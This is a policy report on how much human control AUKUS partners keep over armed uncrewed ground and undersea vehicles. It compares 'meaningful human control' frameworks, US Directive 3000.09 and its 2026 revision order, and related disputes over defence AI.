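# Autonomous Weapons and Human Control in AUKUS Uncrewed Ground and Naval Systems

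## What human control over a weapon means, and what AUKUS is testing

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Under Pillar I, Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Under Pillar II, the three countries jointly develop other advanced military technology, including robotic ground vehicles, drones and uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs), and they intend to arm some of these machines. All three governments say that people will stay responsible for the use of force, but they word it differently. The US refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", the UK to "context-appropriate human involvement", and Australia to controls spread over a weapon's whole life. None of these descriptions specifies what a person decides when a robotic vehicle attacks, or how much that person knows at the time.

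According to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Pillar II started with four fields: cyber capabilities, artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technologies and undersea capabilities. In April 2022 the governments added hypersonic weapons and defences against them, electronic warfare, innovation and information sharing. No common fund pays for the work. By August 2023 Australia had budgeted A$151.6 million over four years without itemising it, the US Department of Defense had requested US$25 million for five named projects (US$10 million of it for equipment that UUVs would carry), and the UK had announced no Pillar II money. So in practice Pillar II looks largely like a set of national programmes that three militaries connect and try out together, each under its own rules.

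The Australian Department of Defence publishes a list of the trials. In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled uncrewed systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the US coast. In July 2025, the partners used autonomous air, land and sea vehicles against a practice amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay, with simulated strikes. Trials on Salisbury Plain in England and in Hawaii followed in March and July 2026. Nearly everything on the list concerns steering, sensing and passing data. The department says a military headquarters directed the simulated strikes, but does not say what anyone approved before a vehicle "fired".

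### Moving by itself and attacking by itself

A machine can be very autonomous without being an autonomous weapon. The usual definition, which US policy has used since 2012, is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. ("Engage" means to use the weapon against a particular target.) In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, submitted as evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Enemark calls these two functions "critical" and thinks AI could handle an armed drone's take-off, landing and navigation without serious ethical concern.

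So a UUV that navigates by itself for weeks but fires only when ordered to is not an autonomous weapon, while a gun fixed to a ship's deck that selects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself is one.

Sensing fits this division less neatly. Recognition software that marks some objects on a screen and ignores others shapes the operator's choice, even if it recommends nothing. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, make this point about systems that only merge sensor data into a picture for commanders, since the picture still influences what the commanders decide. Navigation can matter too, because a vehicle's route determines what it can see and hit.

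### An attack, step by step

Allied forces distinguish deliberate targeting, where planners know the target well ahead, from dynamic targeting, where the target is identified too late for that. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* adopted both terms to match allied doctrine. For dynamic targeting, the US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018) lists the steps find, fix, track, target and engage, followed by an assessment. In plainer words, the sequence for a robotic vehicle watching a road would run as follows.

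1. Detect. A sensor picks up something on the road. A person acts before this point, by choosing where the sensor looks and what it looks for.
2. Identify. Software or a person concludes that the object is a tank and not a tractor. A person can check the image, if there is one.
3. Select. Out of the things identified, software or a person chooses which to attack, and with what.
4. Approve. A person weighs the law, the likely harm to civilians and the risk to friendly troops, and permits the engagement. The permission may cover one object, or every object of some class in a set area and time.
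5. Fire. An operator presses the trigger, or the machine releases the weapon under the permission it already has. With some weapons a person can still call off the attack after launch.
6. Assess. Somebody establishes what the weapon hit and whether to attack again.

Even close allies define a target differently. NATO's definition includes areas, persons and groups of people, and the United States entered a reservation to the alliance's *AJP-3.9* because its own definition is narrower. An approval to attack "the target" could therefore cover more for one partner than for another.

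The person who fires a weapon may make few of the decisions behind the strike. Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, describes an F-16 pilot bombing a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have approved the target. The pilot receives coordinates and an estimate of collateral damage, flies to within range, and presses the release when the aircraft's computer suggests. The pilot typically does not see the compound, gather intelligence about it or assess whether the strike is legal. Ekelhof concludes that human control in such an operation is shared by many people at many points, and that asking whether the pilot has it may be the wrong question.

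That conclusion applies less well to a robotic vehicle that meets enemy troops on a road than to a fixed building that planners have studied for days. The procedures in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) do not apply to close combat or limit self-defence. A ground vehicle in a firefight may have far fewer people involved in its decisions than the F-16 had.

### In, on and out of the loop

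People often describe human control of a weapon in terms of a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a person in the loop, the weapon fires only after someone approves. With a person on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it (US policy calls this an operator-supervised weapon system). With people out of the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires within the mission it received at activation, and nobody needs to watch.

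*Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) uses a finer scale, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, with five levels: (1) a person finds and attacks the target; (2) a program offers several targets and a person chooses; (3) a program selects one target and a person must approve it; (4) a program attacks under human supervision; (5) a program attacks alone. The second and third levels both count as "in the loop", though choosing among several targets is quite a different task from approving a single suggestion.

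The labels also don't show how broad an approval is or how long ago it was given. Suppose a commander approves attacks on "armoured vehicles on this road until noon" at 6:00 a.m., and the robot fires at 11:40. It would be true both that a human approved the attack and that no human approved an attack on that particular vehicle. The difference matters because, under US policy, a weapon that engages only "target groups" selected by a person can still count as semi-autonomous.

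People still have a part in an attack when they are "out of the loop", because they program and launch even a fully autonomous weapon (Scharre and Sayler, 2016). The Harpy, an Israeli munition that Enemark discusses, circles over a large area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, without needing a link to an operator. Its users set a time limit and a boundary, but they cannot count on being able to call it off if people walk up to the radar in the meantime. The F-16 pilot over the compound that night, by contrast, was in the loop but still saw nothing.

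### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" arose because people were dissatisfied with the word "control" alone. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier his ministry had published a doctrine note describing an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

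In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 observed that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so "human control" excludes almost nothing. It called instead for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements: adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting an object as a target, the mission and the weapon's effects; a positive action by a person to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but the group thought control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a new assessment of target, context and effects.

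Much of the later argument depends on where one attack ends and the next begins. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* records that many people also dropped the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, the control might apply to a weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from the weapons that armies already use. They call for informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, a tested weapon, and a trained operator. The reason for starting there, according to an article in Just Security, is that a definition that rules out weapons in uncontroversial use for decades has missed what is new about autonomy. That is a fair objection to a very strict standard, but existing practice includes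 pilots who release bombs on a computer's cue, and long use alone does not show that the control was good.

Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for the UN weapons talks in Geneva in April 2016. They based the concept of meaningful human control on two premises. A machine that applies force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable, and a person who presses "fire" on a computer's indication "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not in control either. From these they derived four requirements, which are predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. Another system may intervene where a weapon works faster than people can, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days.

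Military critics objected to Article 36's list. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* argues that the law of armed conflict already requires commanders to have the information the list calls for, and that requiring a positive action before every attack would lose the speed that makes autonomy attractive. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air University paper, Cook calls the unrefined standard "useless, and potentially harmful", but recommends adopting it with a three-factor test.

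### Tracking and tracing

The philosopher Peter Asaro says a person must decide close to the moment of each attack. Roorda (2015) disagrees in *NATO's Targeting Process*, arguing that weapons performing targeting tasks without direct human input may be lawful in many situations, provided that people follow steps like NATO's and decide when and how to use the weapons under the conditions at the time.

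In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define such control using a theory of responsibility. They draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an act if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They extend the "mechanism" to include machines, crews and procedures, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

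Under the tracking condition, the whole system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Besides getting the right answer, it must behave differently when those reasons or facts are different. The paper's example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without a mistake but was found to be relying on the snow behind the wolves. A target recogniser could likewise pass its trials by relying on the background, then fail on different terrain.

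The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Even if they have all formally approved its use, the condition is not met, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

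Under this theory, Roorda is right that control does not require closeness in time or space. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that existing procedures suffice, because ordering a busy commander to understand a complicated weapon does not ensure that they will. They also judged that the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if allowed to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. The theory has the uncomfortable consequence that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. The standard ensures that someone can be held responsible, but it does not ensure lawful conduct.

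Recent definitions of human control are looser and let people exercise it earlier. The UN expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) reports growing agreement that people may exercise this judgement before deployment. Hepworth and colleagues, who mostly work in Australia, want to replace control with "meaningful human command", modelled on mission command, in which a commander sets the intent and the constraints and trusts subordinates to act. This trust works among soldiers partly because a good subordinate notices when an order no longer fits the situation. It is doubtful that a machine can do the same, and Hepworth and colleagues mark several principles of mission command "Yes and No" for machines.

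### The rules of war and the weapon review

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war and protects civilians, does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control". Three of its rules do most of the work in this debate:

- Distinction: attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at the former. They must also spare fighters who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action.
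- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precaution: attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

Article 36 stresses that no general rule can say when an attack becomes disproportionate, so each case needs a moral judgment. A program can compare numbers, but there is no agreed way to weigh the military value of destroying a bridge against the lives of a family. How often this problem arises depends heavily on where the weapon is used. It seldom arises for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, but it arises constantly for a vehicle at the edge of a village.

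Before a weapon reaches the field, it should also pass a weapon review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Australia and the United Kingdom are parties. The United States is not, and reviews weapons under its own policy. A review covers the weapon and its expected uses, while the commander remains accountable for the particular attack. With an autonomous weapon, more of the burden moves to the reviewers, because if nobody will check each target, they have to establish that the software can tell targets apart in the places where troops will use it. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, noted that the UK did not publish its reviews, so outsiders could not see what kind of human involvement the reviewers had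 assumed.

### Five tests and one vehicle

Five tests come out of these accounts, and public documents can at least sometimes answer them.

- Knowledge of weapon and target: does the person who approves know how the weapon behaves, what it will hit and what is nearby?
- Limits on area and duration: how far and how long can the weapon act on one approval?
- Time to decide: is there enough of it to weigh the decision, or only to react?
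- Power to stop: can a person halt the engagement, and does this survive link loss, meaning the failure or jamming of communications with the vehicle?
- A responsible person: is there someone who understood the weapon, knew that they would answer for it, and can fairly take the blame?

Adding up the answers means little without weights, and ample time to decide does not make up for having no way to stop the weapon. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) treats human control as a weighted score on five similar dimensions, but its literature search found no published weights for them.

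In a hypothetical case, a robotic vehicle guards a road near a village. It carries a heavy weapon, cameras and software that recognises armoured vehicles. Its commander could arrange human approval in four ways.

Under *direct fire*, an operator watches live video from one vehicle, picks each target and shoots. Under *prompted approval*, the software marks a target with a symbol on a map, and an operator overseeing six vehicles has five seconds to approve it. Under *supervised fire*, the vehicle attacks any target it recognises on the road between dawn and noon, unless an operator watching the video cancels the attack within ten seconds. Under *advance approval*, the commander permits attacks on armoured vehicles on the road until noon, and the uncrewed vehicle then operates without a communications link.

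| Test | Direct fire | Prompted approval | Supervised fire | Advance approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of weapon and target | Met | Not met: a symbol only | Partly: sees the target, but the software chose it | Partly: knows the road at dawn, not the later target |
| Limits on area and duration | Met: one target | Met: one target | Met: one road, one morning | Met: one road, one morning |
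| Time to decide | Met, unless under fire | Not met | Partly: enough for an obvious error | Met, but for a forecast |
| Power to stop | Met | Partly: can refuse, cannot recall | Met only while the link holds | Not met |
| A responsible person | Met | Doubtful: the operator could not have known better | Met if commander and operator know the software's errors | Met if the commander knows the software's errors |

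Direct fire and prompted approval both put a person in the loop, but their scores differ almost as much as those of any two columns in the table. If a bus breaks down at ten o'clock beside an approaching armoured vehicle, the operator with direct fire sees it and can wait. The prompted operator sees only the usual symbol. The supervisor has ten seconds to judge whether the harm to the passengers would be excessive. Under advance approval, nobody can carry out the duty of precaution at that point, however careful the commander was at dawn. Much less would be lost by giving the same approval for a mountain pass that all civilians have left.

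Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject both supervised fire and advance approval here. They accept supervision alone only for purely defensive systems, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. For crewed targets, they want a person to approve the attack before it begins, even where no civilians are present. Roorda's reasoning could allow advance approval if the commander judged the conditions properly.

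Radio jamming changes how these forms of control compare. With direct fire or prompted approval, a vehicle that loses its link receives no permission to shoot. With supervised fire, unless the designers have made the vehicle hold its fire when the link is lost, it can keep shooting with nobody watching. It is then operating under advance approval, which the commander never agreed to.

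## United States: Directive 3000.09 and the 2026 order to revise it

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), mainly determines whether US forces may use a robotic vehicle that keeps firing after its radio link fails. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023. Garamone (2023) described its core as unchanged in an official news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

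The directive is an internal order of the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, but by law must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days. The directive covers, from design to use, weapons with autonomous functions, including armed vehicles that people drive remotely. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines or systems that are not weapons.

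### Three classes of weapon

The Department of Defense classifies a weapon by what its operator does, regardless of how advanced its software is. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

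In a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator must choose the targets, but software may do nearly everything else. It can find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects, time the shot and steer the munition. The operator may also select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, but this must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of target, such as a model of tank. So a vehicle allowed to attack any "armoured vehicles on this road until noon" is an autonomous weapon, while one allowed to attack only the six tanks a drone has just filmed at a bridge can count as semi-autonomous.

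Homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, which the US company Anduril has marketed as having an operator "on the loop". The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Used this way, the drone operates as a semi-autonomous weapon even though it could be autonomous.

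### What designers and commanders have to do

The directive's central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it has no general rule that a person must approve each shot. It separately requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and their rules of engagement.

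Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban any class of weapon. An official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". One of the people who updated it wrote in War on the Rocks that two common myths about the directive are that it bans such weapons and that it requires a person in the loop at the tactical level.

The directive is more specific about testing. Before fielding a weapon, the department must test its hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI, and check after software changes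 that the critical safety features still work. The owning service must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests.

The directive accepts some risk that a weapon will attack the wrong thing. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and the directive gives no number for what is acceptable. A single number would be hard to set for every weapon, since a mistaken attack by a ship's gun in mid-ocean and one by a vehicle beside a village have very different consequences. But without a number, outsiders can't tell from the text how reliable a weapon has to be.

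The directive covers some parts of human control much better than others, and is strongest on knowledge of the weapon. Operators need training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and the interface must show clearly what the system is doing and which actions are left to the operator. However, the directive does not require anyone to see the particular target that an autonomous weapon hits. The limits on time and area must match the commander's intentions, but there is no maximum, so a commander could intend an operation that lasts a week and covers a whole strait. The directive also sets no minimum time for a decision.

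The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. This is easy to provide on a vehicle with a working link. A weapon out of contact would need an automatic shutdown, and to trigger it the weapon would have to detect its own mistake, which it has often already failed to do.

### Senior review and its exemptions

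Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the same officials must agree, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Each decision must follow a legal review.

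At the first stage, the officials check the testing plans and the design, including how it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they check that the weapon, its interface, training and doctrine have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment, and that somebody will monitor the weapon in service. If engineers later change the algorithms, targets or intended environment so much that the weapon no longer matches what the officials approved, both reviews start again.

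Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel (broadly, equipment) to defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
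- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

The exempt weapons must still meet the design and testing requirements. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons when the military need is urgent.

The service that owns a weapon must submit it for review, and can ask a working group of officials for advice on whether a review is necessary. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the department's guidance requires a written record of each exemption. But the department does not have to publish that record, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process. The department must give Congress more information. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists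 a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, required until the end of 2029, and a duty to notify Congress of waivers.

### One ground vehicle and one undersea vehicle

Take the hypothetical vehicle on the village road again, and an equally hypothetical UUV with torpedoes. The directive would treat them roughly as follows.

| Machine and mode | Class | Senior review? |
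|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle: operator picks each target on live video | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ground vehicle: operator has five seconds to approve a symbol on a map | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ground vehicle: shoots at drones that attack it, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | No |
| Ground vehicle: attacks any armoured vehicle on the road, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | Probably |
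| Ground vehicle: does the same without a link | Autonomous | Yes |
| UUV: torpedoes one ship that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| UUV: searches a strait for a type of submarine, without a link | Autonomous | Yes |

The second row is the most troubling. The weapon doesn't need senior review because the operator formally selects the target, however little the symbol shows. Its designers would still have to satisfy the department that the arrangement allows appropriate human judgment, and five seconds might be too short for that, but the under secretaries wouldn't make that decision.

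The fourth row is uncertain because of the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. A service could argue that a robot shooting at approaching tanks is defending itself. That argument seems weak if the robot's job is to hold the road. It also depends on whether a tank with a crew inside is "materiel". The directive refers to a departmental dictionary for that word and has no special rule for crewed equipment.

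Jamming could also change a weapon's class. The department counts lost communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and an operator-supervised weapon must let its operator intervene even after a failure. A vehicle that keeps attacking when its link drops therefore does not seem to fit the supervised class and would lose the exemptions that depend on supervision, but one that holds its fire until the link returns would keep them. If the same vehicle has both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, it needs the senior review unless its autonomous mode falls under one of the other exemptions.

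The UUV has fewer ways to avoid the review. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle usually has no operator who could intervene in time, which rules out the exemptions for supervised weapons. Its users could still call it semi-autonomous if they sent it after a particular flotilla. This would be reasonable for a short run towards ships that a person has just identified, but after two days under water it would be much harder to argue that the vehicle will detect only the selected ships.

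The directive does not cover mines, including those laid by a UUV. A mine that detonates when a ship passes therefore needs no senior review under the directive, even though nobody selects the ship.

The directive regulates trials less strictly than operational use. The department defines "fielding" as putting a weapon into operational use, and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Formal development, which triggers the first review, begins only after a fairly late stage of design. An armed American prototype could therefore take part in an AUKUS exercise before any senior official has reviewed it, though the directive's other rules on design and testing would still apply.

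### Why "judgment" and not "control"

In an August 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the US government explained that the wording is flexible because the right amount of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. CRS adds that judgment means people deciding more broadly how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than controlling it manually.

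There is a practical case for this distinction. A crew that fires a homing missile at a tank can't control the missile in its last seconds, but may have chosen the target very carefully. A rule requiring control at every moment would prohibit such missiles, yet still allow an operator to steer a bomb by hand into the wrong building. US officials also argue that automation can spare civilians. In another 2018 paper, the government claimed that automated identification and tracking can help weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage. If that's true of a particular weapon, requiring more manual control could lead to more deaths, but only tests of that weapon can support the claim.

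Critics say the American standard sets no minimum level of human involvement. Article 36 objects that the phrase "human control" on its own excludes almost nothing, and the same objection applies to "human judgment", since somebody always decides to launch. Campaigners want "meaningful human control" instead. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states backed that phrase in a joint statement to the UN expert group in September 2025.

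According to Just Security, "meaningful human control" is just as ambiguous as "appropriate levels of human judgment", and replacing one phrase with the other would settle little by itself. It is harder to decide how long before an attack the human judgment can be made. A crew launching a missile that flies for thirty seconds can judge nearly everything that will happen, while a crew sending a vehicle to search a road all morning has to rely on a forecast of what might happen. US policy allows both if the responsible officials consider the level of judgment appropriate, but they seldom explain their decisions in public, so outsiders cannot compare the two cases.

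### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how the US armed forces decide what to attack. It is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy and described it in a June report, which NDTV republished. The only public edition is still the one from 2018.

A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says that automation is no replacement for human thinking and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the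 law of war. It acknowledges a need for clear ethical guidelines on AI but, according to Bloomberg, does not provide them.

The chapter describes a future and does not authorise anyone to field a system. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon whose software initiated attacks while a person watched would be operator-supervised, and senior officials would have to approve it if it did more than defend. Still, military doctrine shapes what officers train for and what they ask industry to build. Moving operators from approving each attack to monitoring would also change their job a great deal, because their inattention would let an attack proceed instead of delaying it.

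Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This may well describe current practice, depending on what counts as a critical decision and as AI, but it does not describe the rules. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defense official who went further in June, saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses such technology. The directive defines a class of weapons that select and engage targets without an operator, and sets out how officials may approve them. It contains no provision requiring a human in the loop.

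### The order to revise the directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review of the directive every year. Previously, the department had to review its directives only once every ten years.

The memorandum leaves the content of the update fairly open. The new text must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and must fit the administration's general policy on AI in national security. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for reliable, robust, steerable and controllable systems.

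The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only to accuse competitors of disregarding it. The nearest equivalent is "controllability", which means the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That action could be stopping an attack or correcting the software afterwards. The passage on the accountability of commanders covers only free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or require it to keep the phrase.

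By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised directive seemed to have been published. One may still exist, since the department also approved its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The January 2023 text remains the best public guide to US policy, but it may already be out of date.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, was worried about the speed of the revision. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians, and that an adversary might deliberately cause such an incident so that a host country would restrict US bases. He asked whether, and how often, the Pentagon briefs allies when it fields autonomous weapons on their territory or moves them through it, which Australia and the United Kingdom would have reason to want to know.

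The department already appears to struggle to follow its own guidance on AI. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including systems that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that helps teach these guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

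Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The auditors were also checking compliance with a 2021 memo, not with Directive 3000.09. But the directive relies on the same kind of work and requires a monitoring arrangement before any weapon that goes through senior review is fielded. Faster approval would put more of that work on very few specialists.

Hegseth has already shortened some other approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an order of 28 September sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, starting once reviewers have the information they need. The order also forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Avoiding duplicate work is sensible, but whether ten days is enough for a legal review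 depends on the weapon. A net that catches drones should need much less study than software that picks its own targets.

### Proposals for new definitions

The order set off a debate about which systems the revised directive should cover. The directive's current definition of an autonomous weapon system works well for a missile or an armed vehicle, but less well when software on a headquarters computer chooses a target and assigns it to one of many drones. To close that gap, *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

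The proposal comes from people who want the US to adopt autonomy faster. They point out that a typical strike by a single small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, and they see no way to control many drones at once without software to coordinate them. They also argue that the present definition is already based on function, so applying it to command software would be consistent with it.

That argument is convincing for software that can order an attack by itself. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and a developer might use that exclusion to keep the most important decision out of review. But CSIS goes too far in suggesting that the directive should cover any agent inside the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". A program that routes fuel to aircraft could meet that description. The narrower wording, which requires that the system select and engage targets,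 would be easier to apply, but software that only recommends targets to a person would still not count as an autonomous weapon, even if that person approves them hurriedly.

Just Security proposes keeping the three classes and clarifying the boundaries between them. In its main example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It isn't clear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one, or who would be responsible if they hit something else.

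The directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon to stop or ask an operator if it can't complete an engagement as its commander intended. But this helps only if the commander stated what should happen when the formation broke up, and if the drones can tell that it has. A better definition could require both, or set a time after which a person must select the group again. The article also recommends clarifying how the classes apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, since some companies now offer them for military planning.

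### May a supplier refuse?

Early in 2026, the dispute over definitions became a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic supplied Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks but wanted to keep safeguards against its use in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. A Pentagon order required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic rejected the changes to its contract, the Pentagon took coercive measures that Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented for a prominent US technology firm. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk. By October, Anthropic had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington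 to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

NSPM-11 supports the department's position. It calls for contract terms or other means to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, and it directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. The government's concern is reasonable, because a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle would endanger the troops using it. But a usage limit agreed before deployment is different from the ability to switch a system off remotely. Without such limits, "any lawful use" includes autonomous weapons that pass the department's own reviews, so protection against using an unreliable model would depend on those reviews and the law.

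### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for a new military headquarters, the US Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, reported that a one-page memo of 30 November had set the command's timetable. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to integrate the armed forces and industry so that they can quickly build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems in large numbers.

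Sources disagree about how much of this requires action by Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires statutory authority. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create the command under existing law, but its planned budget and purchasing powers may need legislation and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. A Senate committee's defense bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget. Support in Congress as a whole looked uncertain in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

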